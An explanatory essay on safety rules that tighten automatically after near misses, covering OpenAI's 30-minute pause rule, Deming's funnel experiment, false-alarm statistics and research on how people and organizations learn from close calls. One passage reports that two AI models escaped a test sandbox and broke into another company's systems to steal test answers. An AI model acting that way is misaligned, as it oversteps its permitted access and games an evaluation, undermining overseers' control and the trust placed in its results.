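# Oversight rules that tighten automatically after near misses

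## What an automatically tightening rule is

An automatically tightening rule is a safety rule that becomes stricter when a specified event occurs, without anyone having to make a new decision. Nuclear regulators, stock exchanges, banking supervisors and legislatures have all written such rules, and companies that train AI models have begun to do so. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance how to respond to an accident or near miss.

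OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement published on August 18, describes a compact example. OpenAI runs monitoring software on its more capable models during training and testing with access to tools. If the software identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as a procedure that calls for an immediate pause. OpenAI's wording is a little softer. The teams are "expected to pause", and the company presents the procedure as its current implementation, which it can presumably change.

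The likely violation is the rule's trigger, the observable condition, fixed in advance, that starts a response. The response here is a pause. In other rules it is a report, an investigation, an inspection or a stricter standard. The decision-makers are the three teams, who can stop the response by showing that the alert is false. The rule has no reset condition, which is a stated condition under which oversight returns to its earlier level. OpenAI does not say what must be true before a paused run may start again. The same statement does include a reset condition for a large number of research workloads, which stay paused until staff have moved them to a new security standard.

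A rule is a ratchet if it is harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, a safety standard would be a ratchet if a legislature could tighten it by simple majority but needed a two-thirds vote to relax it. A rule without a reset condition is not necessarily a ratchet, since the staff who paused a run might be able to restart it the next morning on their own authority.

A rule is automatic if its response follows from the trigger unless someone with authority acts to stop it. Under the 30-minute rule, doubt counts in favor of pausing, so pausing is the default, although people still have to carry it out. That same month, US lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their AI systems had been involved in security incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news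 article on Rep. Lieu's website. This response was predictable after a run of frightening news, but it was not automatic, because no earlier law obliged Congress to act and nothing would have followed if its members had lost interest.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either through luck or because a later safeguard worked. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, gives a hospital example. A nurse brings a patient's pills to the wrong man in a shared room. He sees that they are not his and alerts the nurse instead of taking them. A confused patient might have swallowed them. According to the primer, a near miss differs from a preventable injury only in its outcome.

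In that story, no procedure kept the wrong patient from taking the pills. He just happened to be paying attention. Suppose instead that the nurse had scanned his wristband and the scanner had rejected the match. The first mistake would have been the same, but a safeguard would have caught it as designed. The lucky escape gives the hospital no evidence that any of its barriers work, while the rejected scan shows that one barrier failed and the next one held. The hospital then has to decide how often it wants to depend on the last barrier.

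Definitions of "near miss" vary. The US military's health glossary, Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), reserves the term for an event that did not reach the patient, also known as a "good catch", and uses "no-harm event" for one that reached the patient but did no damage. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) takes almost the opposite view, defining near misses as events that might well have ended in disaster but by chance did not. The broad definition covers both. Its drawback is that people disagree about which kind of near miss they are looking at. *Interpreting near misses*, an article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, separates "resilient" near misses, in which prevention worked, from "vulnerable" ones, in which only luck did, but adds that these are more two ways of seeing an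 event than two kinds of event. If a rule's trigger depends on this distinction, people will therefore argue about it just when the rule is supposed to tighten.

Near misses matter to rule-makers mostly because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A rule that tightens only after injuries ignores most of these incidents, but tightening after every incident will produce more false alarms, where the rule tightens although the underlying danger has not risen.

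### What can fire the rule

The 30-minute rule has an incident trigger, which means it takes effect after something has happened, such as a breach or a close call. A capability threshold takes effect when an AI model is able to do certain things, whether or not anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's statement also includes an example of a capability threshold. On August 7 the company determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its published safety policy. It then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, having previously required it only for training and evaluations.

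The same event can be both an incident and evidence of capability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a locked-down test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a test. This was plainly an incident, but several experts interviewed for Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) said the models also appeared to have crossed the critical capability level, at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development.

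Wei and Heim divide the path to an accident into four stages, which helps to show where a rule's trigger sits. A hazard is a dangerous condition within a system. A situation arises when that condition meets the outside world, and a near miss or a harm event follows. A capability threshold triggers at the hazard stage, while many reporting laws apply only at the end. Earlier triggers leave more time to act but rely on weaker evidence that anything is wrong. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes acting before harm when three conditions hold together: the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. The paper bases this proposal on the World Health Organization's smallpox rule, under which a country must report even a single case.

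The wording of a trigger can determine whether an incident counts. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as the research organization GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). Exemptions can also leave serious incidents unreported. Wei and Heim describe US state laws that excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data. Companies then failed to report thefts even when the intruders had also taken the encryption key. A trigger can instead be purely mechanical, such as a limit on the computing power a model may use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that such limits are harder to game but may not track the risk.

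### The argument for binding oneself in advance

One reason to set the rule before an event, rather than decide afterwards, is that attention fades. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, observes that an economic crisis, a scandal or the recovery from a war can make it fairly easy to assemble a two-thirds majority that would be out of reach in normal times. A rule passed then can stay in force after that support fades. A near miss may never produce such a majority because, according to AIHA, most people take near misses for false alarms until something bad happens.

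The people who must act also have reasons not to. In Sánchez-Cuenca's basic example, A promises to repay B tomorrow for a favor today, but once B has done the favor, A gains by breaking the promise. Similarly, a developer can easily promise a safety pause while no training run is at stake, but has a strong reason to break that promise when the pause is due. OpenAI reported that its tighter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a manager facing the same consequences will find it easy to believe that an alert is probably nothing.

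The remaining premise is that a promise made earlier is harder to evade than a decision nobody has taken yet. Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes two ways to make a promise harder to evade. One is to remove an option, as Hernán Cortés did when he sank his boats so that his men could not retreat. The other is to attach a penalty to it, as a dieter does when he authorizes his boss to cut his wages by 5% for every kilo he gains in a month. Published safety rules work mainly through a penalty, usually the embarrassment of being seen to break them.

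Let *b* be the value that the decision-maker places on the harm a pause would avoid, *c* the loss the decision-maker would bear from pausing, and *r* the penalty for breaking the promise. Without a promise, the decision-maker pauses only if *b* > *c*. With one, the condition becomes *b* + *r* > *c*. The promise therefore changes behavior only when the decision-maker would rather have carried on and *r* is large enough to make pausing the better option. In some of these cases a company gives too little weight to harm that would fall on outsiders, while in others carrying on was the right decision. The penalty *r* is the same in both, and much of the dispute over automatic rules is about which kind of case is more common.

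*r* is also easy to overestimate. In 1985 the US Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which aimed to balance the budget by 1991 and prescribed automatic spending cuts if the deficit exceeded its targets by a wide margin. Congress exempted important programs from the start, revised the schedule in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990, and the 1991 deficit came to $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca argues that whoever can pass a rule can normally undo it, because rules are not physical devices. Making a rule harder to undo usually means making it harder to pass. The exception is a rule that needs only a simple majority to adopt but a larger one to change, so the asymmetry that makes a ratchet awkward to live with also helps make it credible.

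Another remedy is to give the decision to someone who does not bear *c*. The 30-minute rule does this only partly, since the research team, whose work a pause delays, is one of the three that judge the alert. Giving an outside decision-maker more autonomy makes the commitment more believable, but it also gives them more scope to use that power against the people who granted it.

### The argument against

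The author of a rule cannot foresee the event. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials, Haldane and Madouros (2012) argue that nobody can fully define the future states of the world, let alone attach probabilities to them, and that even chess grandmasters cannot fully evaluate more than five moves ahead. Cortés's gamble shows the risk, because with the boats gone he had no way out if the campaign went badly.

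Because the response is fixed before the event is known, it may not suit the cause. A pause in training works well against a model that is currently misbehaving, but it doesn't fix vulnerable shared software that gives many projects a path to the internet, and that path will still be there when training resumes. OpenAI's statement lists the removal of such shared services as separate engineering work. A pause alone would have looked decisive without removing the vulnerability.

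Sánchez-Cuenca reports an objection about timing from the political scientist Adam Przeworski. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, but governments are generally already under pressure when they bind themselves, so the pressures that lead to bad decisions also shape the commitments. If so, it may be hard to pass good rules while a crisis has everyone's attention. The objection isn't decisive, because governments can also learn from a crisis and act after it. In Sánchez-Cuenca's example from 17th-century England, a king who knows from experience that he will seize money in wartime can bind himself during peace. The best time to write a rule may be a calm interval after a scare, if people still care enough to do it.

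Haldane and Madouros conclude from this uncertainty that rules should be simple and coarse, so that policy responds to large disturbances and not to every small one. They do not conclude that officials should rely on case-by-case judgment alone. On their view, committing to rules is less of a problem than making them too detailed.

Too much detail leads to overfitting, which means fitting a rule so closely to past events that it protects poorly against different ones. Statisticians use the word for a model that is based on too few cases and includes their accidental features as if they were a pattern. Mark Twain's everyday example appears in the University of Virginia's *The chapter epigraphs from Pudd'nhead Wilson's New Calendar*. A cat that sits down on a hot stove-lid will never sit on a hot one again, but she will never sit on a cold one either. She has learned to avoid stove-lids when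 she needed to learn to avoid heat. Her rule fits her one experience perfectly, but it keeps her off harmless cold lids and will not keep her off a hot baking tray. Safety officials who write a rule after a single accident also have only one case to learn from.

### Five questions

Whether a given rule is good depends on its record, so these arguments alone can't settle it. Five questions help establish that record.

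1. What fired the rule? It may have been an accident, a near miss, a capability, or a number that stands in for one of these.
2. What followed? The written response and the actual one can differ, especially where the rule tells people what they are "expected" to do.
3. Who could override it, and did they? An override that nobody uses may reflect a well-chosen trigger, or officials who are afraid to touch it.
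4. How did it relax? It may have met a reset condition, someone may have decided to loosen it, or it may still be in force because no one wants to be responsible for removing it.
5. Was the next failure of the same kind? If it was, the rule did not even prevent a repeat. If a different failure came through the same underlying weakness, the rule was overfitted. If no failure came at all, the rule may have worked, or the original event may have been so rare that it was unlikely to recur anyway.

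## Deming's funnel: how reacting to every miss can make things worse

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician known for teaching quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, used a simple experiment to show what happens when managers respond to every error. An operator drops a marble through a funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target on it, marks where the marble stops, and drops it again. Even if nobody moves the funnel, the marble keeps stopping in different places. Deming said his aim was "to demonstrate the unbelievable losses from over adjustment" (quoted in Olsen, 2007, *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*). He credited the idea to another statistician, Lloyd Nelson, according to Georgantzas and Orsini's *Tampering Dynamics*.

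Between drops the operator follows one of four rules:

1. Leave the funnel over the target.
2. Measure the last miss and move the funnel that far in the opposite direction, starting from where the funnel is now.
3. Do the same, but start from the target.
4. Move the funnel to the spot where the last marble stopped.

To see what each rule does, suppose the marble moves only left or right and the target is at zero. Let *e*ₙ be the distance the marble rolls on drop *n*, positive to the right and negative to the left, so that it stops at the funnel's position plus *e*ₙ. The rolls are independent, average zero, and have variance σ² (the average squared distance).

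Under Rule 1 the funnel stays at zero, so the variance of the stopping points is σ². Under Rule 2 the first marble stops at *e*₁, and the operator moves the funnel to −*e*₁. The second marble stops at *e*₂ − *e*₁, and the operator moves the funnel back by that amount, to −*e*₂. After each drop the funnel sits at minus the latest roll, so from the second drop on, each marble stops at *e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₋₁. The rolls are independent, so the variance of this difference is the sum of their variances, 2σ². The variance doubles because each correction responds to a roll that is already over and adds that roll's randomness to the next drop.

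Rule 3 places the funnel as far from the target as the last marble stopped, but on the opposite side. A marble that stops far to the right sends the next one far to the left. Each roll adds its own randomness, so after *n* drops the variance is *n*σ². Rule 4 produces the same variance without the repeated change of sides, and the marble wanders off in a random walk. Georgantzas and Orsini compare Rule 3 to an arms race and Rule 4 to the children's game of whispering a story from one to the next.

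Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* reprints a run of 15 drops from one of Deming's books, with the same rolls under all four rules.

| Rule | Where drop *n* stops | Variance | Largest miss in Reshef's 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *e*ₙ | σ² | 5 |
| 2 | *e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₋₁ | 2σ² | 10 |
| 3 | *e*ₙ − *e*ₙ₋₁ + *e*ₙ₋₂ − … | *n*σ² | 16 |
| 4 | *e*ₙ + *e*ₙ₋₁ + … + *e*₁ | *n*σ² | 7 |

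Rule 4 looks fairly harmless in such a short run, but from the fourth drop onward every marble stopped on the same side of the target.

Rule 2 is the tempting one. Olsen, who teaches the experiment with a toy dart gun, reports that when the first dart lands to the right, some of the class always tell the shooter to aim left. The only way to do better than Rule 1 is to change the apparatus, for example by lowering the funnel.

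### Two kinds of variation

The theory behind the funnel comes from Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, compares a manufacturer to a marksman who aims at a bull's-eye and often misses, and asks how much of the variation to leave to chance. He attributes some variation to chance causes, the many unknown influences that are always present. Other variation has an assignable cause, which an engineer can find and remove. Deming later called these common causes and special causes.

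Shewhart tells them apart by calculating, from past output, the limits within which chance alone would normally keep the results. A result outside the limits is a reason to look for a cause. One of the book's examples follows two types of telephone apparatus for a year. About 3% of each type was defective in its worst month, but only type A's result fell outside its limits. Type A had 15 defective pieces out of 498, compared with an average of about five defective pieces a month. Type B had three out of 99, and three bad pieces in a small batch can easily be bad luck.

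Shewhart was clear that mathematics alone could not justify such limits and that they had to work in practice. In one trial, engineers testing a new insulating material found results outside the limits, looked for causes and found several. After they removed these, a new series of tests stayed inside the limits, and considerably more work found nothing further. The limits would sometimes mislead engineers, but Shewhart thought it enough that they worked in most cases.

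The two mistakes to avoid are thus adjusting a process that is better left alone and failing to adjust one that needs it. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, adds that chance variation still needs attention, but from management. A worker whose results stay within the limits can do nothing about the remaining errors, because they come from the design, the materials or the training, all of which management can change. In Deming's experience, such faults of the system accounted for about 85% of the trouble.

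The same article illustrates the difference with a trucking company. The 150 drivers at one of its terminals made 617 recorded mistakes in a year, an average of 4.1 each, and the company sent the same warning letter after every one. Deming calculated that a driver would rarely make 12 or more by chance. Seven drivers had reached that number, but they accounted for only 18% of the mistakes, so most of the letters went to drivers who were being blamed for problems in the system. Even the seven had driven unusually hard routes or very high mileage, which explained their high totals.

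The letters are a small example of a fixed response triggered by an incident. Each letter dealt with one mistake by one driver, and nothing in the procedure led anyone to ask why drivers kept leaving cartons behind. That defect matters most for safety rules. A rule that answers every near miss with a new restriction on the people closest to it can run for years without leading anyone to ask why the near misses keep happening.

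### Where the comparison with regulation fails

The funnel demonstration assumes a stable process already centered on the target. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that this is uncommon in continuous-process industries, where engineers have adjusted their equipment with excellent results for decades.

Suppose somebody bumps the table, so that every marble now stops an extra distance *d* to the right. Under Rule 1, the average squared miss rises to σ² + *d*² and stays there. Under Rule 2, the operator's first correction removes *d*, and the average squared miss settles at 2σ² as before. Rule 2 is therefore better whenever *d* is larger than σ. Reacting to the last miss makes things worse unless something big has changed. Little usually changes in a mature technology, but regulators of AI models have less reason to assume such stability, because developers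 replace the models with more capable ones every few months.

Safety rules also tend to move in one direction. Suppose that a marble landing to the right of the target is dangerous, while one landing to the left is only wasteful, and that the operator moves the funnel only after a dangerous miss, shifting it left by the size of that miss. This ratchet is not one of Deming's four rules. It keeps the funnel to the left of the target by the size of the largest rightward roll so far, so another dangerous miss requires an even larger roll to the right. After 19 drops, the chance of a dangerous miss on the next drop is about one in 20, because each of the 20 rolls is equally likely to be the largest.

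So the ratchet does make dangerous misses rarer, by setting the standard at the worst event on record. That leaves no margin for anything worse, and the waste on the other side never goes down. If a marble on the right means a plane crash, that waste may be justified. Deming's demonstration doesn't show whether it is, because variance treats misses on either side as equally bad.

Finally, a near miss leaves logs, damaged parts and witnesses, while a marble leaves only a mark on the paper. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, study how organizations interpret their history from infrequent events. They point out that an organization has to balance its need for members to agree on an interpretation with its need for that interpretation to be correct. An investigator who finds a cracked bolt doesn't need a control chart to know that the bolt should be replaced.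 It is harder to tell whether the problem is that one bolt or the way the company buys bolts, but a single case can sometimes settle this too. In another of Deming's examples, a shoe manufacturer blamed careless operators for constant trouble with the sewing machines until a few tests traced the trouble to cheap thread.

### False alarms when events are rare

Many safety rules nevertheless rely on counts, and near misses of a given kind are often too few for Shewhart's method to work well. Suppose an industry has an average of two near misses a year, and a rule tightens oversight in any year with four or more. If the events occur independently and at a constant average rate λ, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!. With λ = 2, the probability of three or fewer is

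e⁻²(1 + 2 + 2 + 4/3) ≈ 0.857.

The rule therefore fires by chance in about 14% of years. The probability that it fires at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.857¹⁰, or about 79%, even though the danger has not changed. If the true rate doubles to four a year, the rule fires in about 57% of years and misses the doubling in the other 43%.

Moving the threshold reduces one mistake at the expense of the other:

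| Rule tightens at | Fires in a given year, rate still 2 | Fires at least once in ten years, rate still 2 | Fires in a given year, rate doubled to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | 98% | 76% |
| 4 or more | 14% | 79% | 57% |
| 5 or more | 5% | 42% | 37% |
| 6 or more | 2% | 15% | 21% |

None of these thresholds works very well. The formula that Deming used for the truck drivers would put the limit at about 8.5 events a year, and even if the underlying rate doubled, the count would exceed that in only about 2% of years. Such a strict limit can work in a factory, which produces new data every day, but a regulator can get more data only by waiting. A rule that tightened after ten events in three years would tighten by chance in about 8% of three-year periods and would detect a doubled rate in about 76%, but the evidence might take three years to arrive.

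A false alarm is also hard to recognize afterwards. If the tightening has no effect and the rate is still two, the next year's count has an 86% chance of falling below the threshold anyway. Officials who tightened the rule will usually see the number drop and can easily conclude that the tightening worked. If the rule is a ratchet, the extra restrictions stay, and the next false alarm adds more.

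These figures depend on the Poisson assumptions, which near misses often violate. One fault in a shared component can cause several events, and publicity about one event can prompt people to report others. If near misses still averaged two a year but came in pairs, the rule would fire by chance in 26% of years instead of 14%. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014), in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, found that the assumption of independence failed once they counted not only major nuclear disasters but also less serious events, which are what a near-miss rule counts.

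### Better reporting looks like more danger

Now suppose that the industry averages four near misses a year but companies report only half of them, at random. The regulator sees an average of two. If every company then starts to report everything, the regulator sees an average of four, and the chance that the rule fires in a given year rises from 14% to 57%. The same rise would occur if the danger doubled, so the regulator cannot tell from the yearly count which has happened.

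The rule thus penalizes an industry for becoming more honest. Companies that understand this have a reason to keep reporting only half their near misses, or fewer, which deprives the regulator of the information the rule depends on. More activity has a similar effect, as with the truckers who had driven the most miles. A regulator can correct for activity by counting near misses per flight or per mile. Correcting for reporting is harder, because nobody knows how many events went unreported. If reported near misses double while accidents too serious to hide stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation, though such accidents may be too rare to show a trend.

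An investigation is therefore usually a better automatic response to a high count than a stricter standard. Investigators can find out whether the cause was chance, a change in reporting or activity, or a real deterioration. Tightening the standard means assuming a real deterioration, which would often be wrong in the examples above.

### When one event should change a great deal

How much one event should change an estimate depends on what people believed before it. To calculate this with Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible rates, and updates it with the evidence. For Poisson events, a convenient prior is the gamma distribution with shape *a* and exposure *b*. It is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* events in *b* years, and the expected rate is *a*/*b*. After *y* more events in *E* more years, the expected rate becomes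 (*a* + *y*)/(*b* + *E*).

With a shape of 2 and four years of exposure, the expected rate is 2/4 = 0.5 events a year. If one event occurs in the next year, the expected rate rises to 3/5 = 0.6. The change is small because everyone already expected an event about every two years.

An engineer might instead be 95% sure that a certain failure is impossible, and give the remaining 5% to the possibility that it happens at a rate of 0.5 a year. The expected rate is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If the failure then happens once, it rules out the first theory, and all the probability moves to the second. The expected rate jumps to 0.5, a 20-fold increase. Ten quiet years beforehand would have raised the engineer's confidence that the failure was impossible above 99.9%, but a single failure would still have reduced it to zero.

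Few engineers who say "impossible" mean it literally, but the result also holds for a more careful claim. Suppose the engineer is 95% sure that the rate is one failure in a thousand years. One failure within a year cuts that confidence to about 6% and raises the expected rate to about 0.47 failures a year.

Nuclear power has had a dispute of this kind. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) reports that past accidents suggest one major accident every 25 years in a fleet of 400 reactors, while engineering models suggest one every 2,500 years. The 2011 core meltdowns at Fukushima, Japan, should count for much more with someone who believed the engineering models than with someone who believed the estimate from past accidents.

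Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, calculated in several ways how much Fukushima raised the estimated rate of meltdowns. They counted ten core meltdowns in the history of nuclear power, including Fukushima. When they assumed a constant rate, Fukushima raised the estimate by only 7% to 8%, even with a gamma prior based on engineering studies, because it added just one meltdown to a record that began in the 1950s. They preferred a model in which the rate can change over time. Because most of the meltdowns happened early on, that model's estimate had fallen a long way by 2010, and Fukushima raised it about tenfold. The two calculations used the same evidence but different assumptions about whether the early accidents still described the reactors of 2011.

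A rule can allow for this difference by having two triggers. For events that are expected to happen sometimes, it can tighten oversight when the count reaches a threshold, set high enough to keep false alarms tolerable. For events that the safety case rules out, it can tighten oversight after just one. The World Health Organization's smallpox rule is of the second kind, since the disease has been officially eradicated. A hospital could likewise count most medication errors but respond at once if a nurse scanned the wrong patient's wristband and the scanner accepted it. The hospital should then also check every other procedure that relies on the scanner, because the event has disproved a claim they all depend on.

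## Experiments on what people learn from near misses

People who hear about a near miss may change their estimate of the danger by more or less than the statistics justify, or in the wrong direction. Much of the evidence comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University's business school. Their experiments suggest that narrow escapes often make people bolder.

### Judging a lucky manager

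In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked participants to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Some participants were students, and others were NASA employees or contractors. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and the manager who failed significantly lower. Chance helped determine whether the mission ended in a near miss or a failure, so the ratings partly rewarded luck. An organization that promotes people based on such ratings will tend to promote some who took bad risks and were lucky.

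Dillon and Tinsley next studied people's own choices. In one experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover day by day for payoffs. All of them received data on failures and estimates of wheel damage, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. That group made riskier choices. The researchers' explanation is that a history of escapes can make a situation feel less dangerous without changing the calculated probability of failure. If that is right, better statistics alone won't correct the problem, because the participants already had statistics.

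But people are sometimes right to feel safer after a near miss. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman notes in *Warning, or False Alarm?* that safety professionals already know a behavior is dangerous, so a near miss reminds them of that. Other people may have little idea how often near misses turn into accidents. A homeowner who doesn't know how often hurricanes flood the house learns something reassuring from each dry year, but one with a reliable flood map learns almost nothing.

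Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, tested how near misses affect decisions about insurance and evacuation. People given near-miss information chose less insurance, and some chose none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. They were also less willing to evacuate. Specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters responded as the general public did. In the evacuation experiment, participants were told the probability of damage, which varied, and near-miss information still affected their choices. This is harder to defend as sensible learning, because they did not have to infer the odds from their own luck.

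### "It almost happened" and "it was avoided"

The same near miss can also make people more careful. Tinsley and colleagues found that people took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern appeared in scenarios about evacuating from a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water.

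The researchers' account on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website about disaster risk, gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because of a random pattern of trees. The owner can conclude that the house is safe where it stands and see no reason to act, or recognize that the mudslide would have destroyed it if the trees had grown differently and see a reason to act.

This gives whoever writes the incident report some influence over the response. A hospital could record the same rejected wristband scan as a success for the scanner or as a nurse almost giving a patient the wrong drug.

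Most of these experiments asked people to respond to short scenarios. This method can isolate the effect of a few words, which is hard to do in a real organization, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether it would persist after several people argued about the event in a meeting.

### An independent test

*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven datasets from a computer game played by 841 students in Australia and Britain. In each of 400 rounds, students chose a house in one of three villages and earned points unless a disaster damaged it. One village was safe. In another, disasters struck one round in 100 and damaged 90% of the houses. In the third, they struck one round in ten and damaged an average of 9%. Each house in the two risky villages therefore had a 0.9% chance of damage per round, and the screen displayed the odds throughout.

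A near miss in this game was a disaster that damaged other houses in the player's village but not the player's own. After a near miss, the share of players who moved house rose by 14 percentage points in the village with rare disasters and by 8 points in the village with frequent ones. After a direct hit, it rose by 53 and 45 points, respectively. Disasters in a different village had no clear effect.

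Liang and colleagues found that near misses made people slightly more cautious, the opposite of what Dillon and Tinsley found in 2008. The display may explain some of the difference. It marked the damaged houses around the player's own in black, which made it hard to overlook how close the disaster had come. That would fit the 2012 findings on interpretation, but Liang and colleagues did not vary the display to test this.

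The players' reactions also show that people can act cautiously without becoming safer. After their first direct hit, 474 of 681 players moved, but 185 of them only moved to another house in the same village, so they paid a small moving cost and faced the same risk. The reaction was also brief. About 70% of players moved in the round after the disaster, but only 25% moved in the round after that. Some players who fled to the safe village later returned to a risky one and were hit again.

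Two other studies also had contrasting results. In *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, which reports wheel-of-fortune experiments with 51 and 104 participants, people felt luckier when the wheel narrowly missed a major penalty. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, instead linked close calls to a greater sense of risk. Of the 106 students who had had a close call in the past year, 78% to 91% reported higher perceived risk, depending on the hazard. Of the 58 who had suffered a severe injury, 98% did. The survey can't show that the close calls caused the concern, because students who do more dangerous work have both more close calls and more reason to worry.

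The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a near miss prompts less caution than an injury or loss from the same hazard. The claim that near misses generally make people reckless is too strong.

### Airlines and rockets

Organizations might learn better from near misses than individuals do, because they have investigators, records and regulators. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested this in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, using US airline data from 1990 to 2007. The data covered 64 airlines, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). Their statistical model of event counts allowed for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses that involved an obvious danger, such as a fire or a build-up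 of ice, but not after other near misses.

In Georgetown McDonough School of Business' *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, lead researcher Peter Madsen says that people learned from a near miss only if it fell into a recognized category and they knew that the category had caused accidents before. Airlines thus learned from near misses that resembled past crashes, but the study found no improvement after those that revealed a kind of accident that had not happened yet, even though these are the most valuable. An automatic rule can easily reproduce this overfitting if its author bases the list of triggers on old accident reports.

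The researchers give Southwest Flight 1455 as an example of an unrecognized danger. In March 2000, its pilots made a steep, fast approach to a short runway at Burbank, California. The plane went through a metal blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Earlier approaches of the same kind had worked, so they would have looked like successes.

Even when instruments record every close call, it can be unclear what the count means. In one month at four US airports, surveillance data showed no taxiway collisions between aircraft but 40 situations in which two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had 21 of these and Memphis had five, but Memphis had far fewer aircraft interactions, so its rate was more than three times Atlanta's. Madsen and colleagues ask whether such figures show a greater risk of collision or greater skill at keeping aircraft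 close together, which is impossible to tell from the count.

The airline study also cannot show whether airlines or regulators did the learning. If a regulator orders changes after a crash, every airline may improve without drawing any lesson of its own. The study found no improvement after less obvious near misses, but accidents are so rare that it might have missed a small one.

*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) studied organizations that launched rockets into orbit between 1957 and 2004. It found that they learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and forgot what they learned from failures more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much they learned. The University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) summarizes the study as showing that organizations that fail spectacularly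 often do better in the long run.

Part of the reason may be that failures are investigated more thoroughly. In October 2002, insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA kept flying. Two flights later, foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return and killed its crew of seven. Within months, a commission had gone through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. The launch study compares failures and successes that were followed by very different amounts of investigation, so it doesn't show how much NASA would have learned from Atlantis if it had investigated that flight as thoroughly as Columbia's.

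Studies that compare an organization with its own record can also mistake chance for learning. Suppose a company makes ten launches and two fail, in random order. If one launch fails, the other nine include one failure, so the chance that the next launch fails is 1/9. If it succeeds, the other nine include two failures, so the chance is 2/9. Failure seems to halve the risk, although the company has learned nothing. This bias shrinks as the record gets longer, and it can't explain why airlines improved after other companies' accidents. But it is a reason to be careful with claims about how much an organization learned from its own accidents.

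### Learning and then forgetting

Even a real improvement in safety may fade. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on drug companies between 1997 and 2004. A serious error leads a company to focus more on safety and less on innovation or efficiency. This effect then weakens, and the company's renewed focus on other goals leads to later errors.

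The University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes a sample of 146 companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error. These errors included withdrawing a drug for safety reasons, having to add a boxed warning to its label, and failing to win approval for a new drug. After an error, companies filed significantly fewer patent applications, did more drug testing, and published more scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. This caution declined over time.

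Patents and trial articles are indirect measures of attention, and they don't show whether the drugs became safer. A company may also run more trials because the regulator has asked for more evidence. Still, the decline matters for reset conditions, because many people would relax a rule after a few years without incident. The University of Texas at Austin lists a long period without serious errors among the causes of forgetting, and Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, says that such a period does not justify a weaker focus on safety. A better reset condition would require both a quiet period and evidence that someone has found and fixed the fault.

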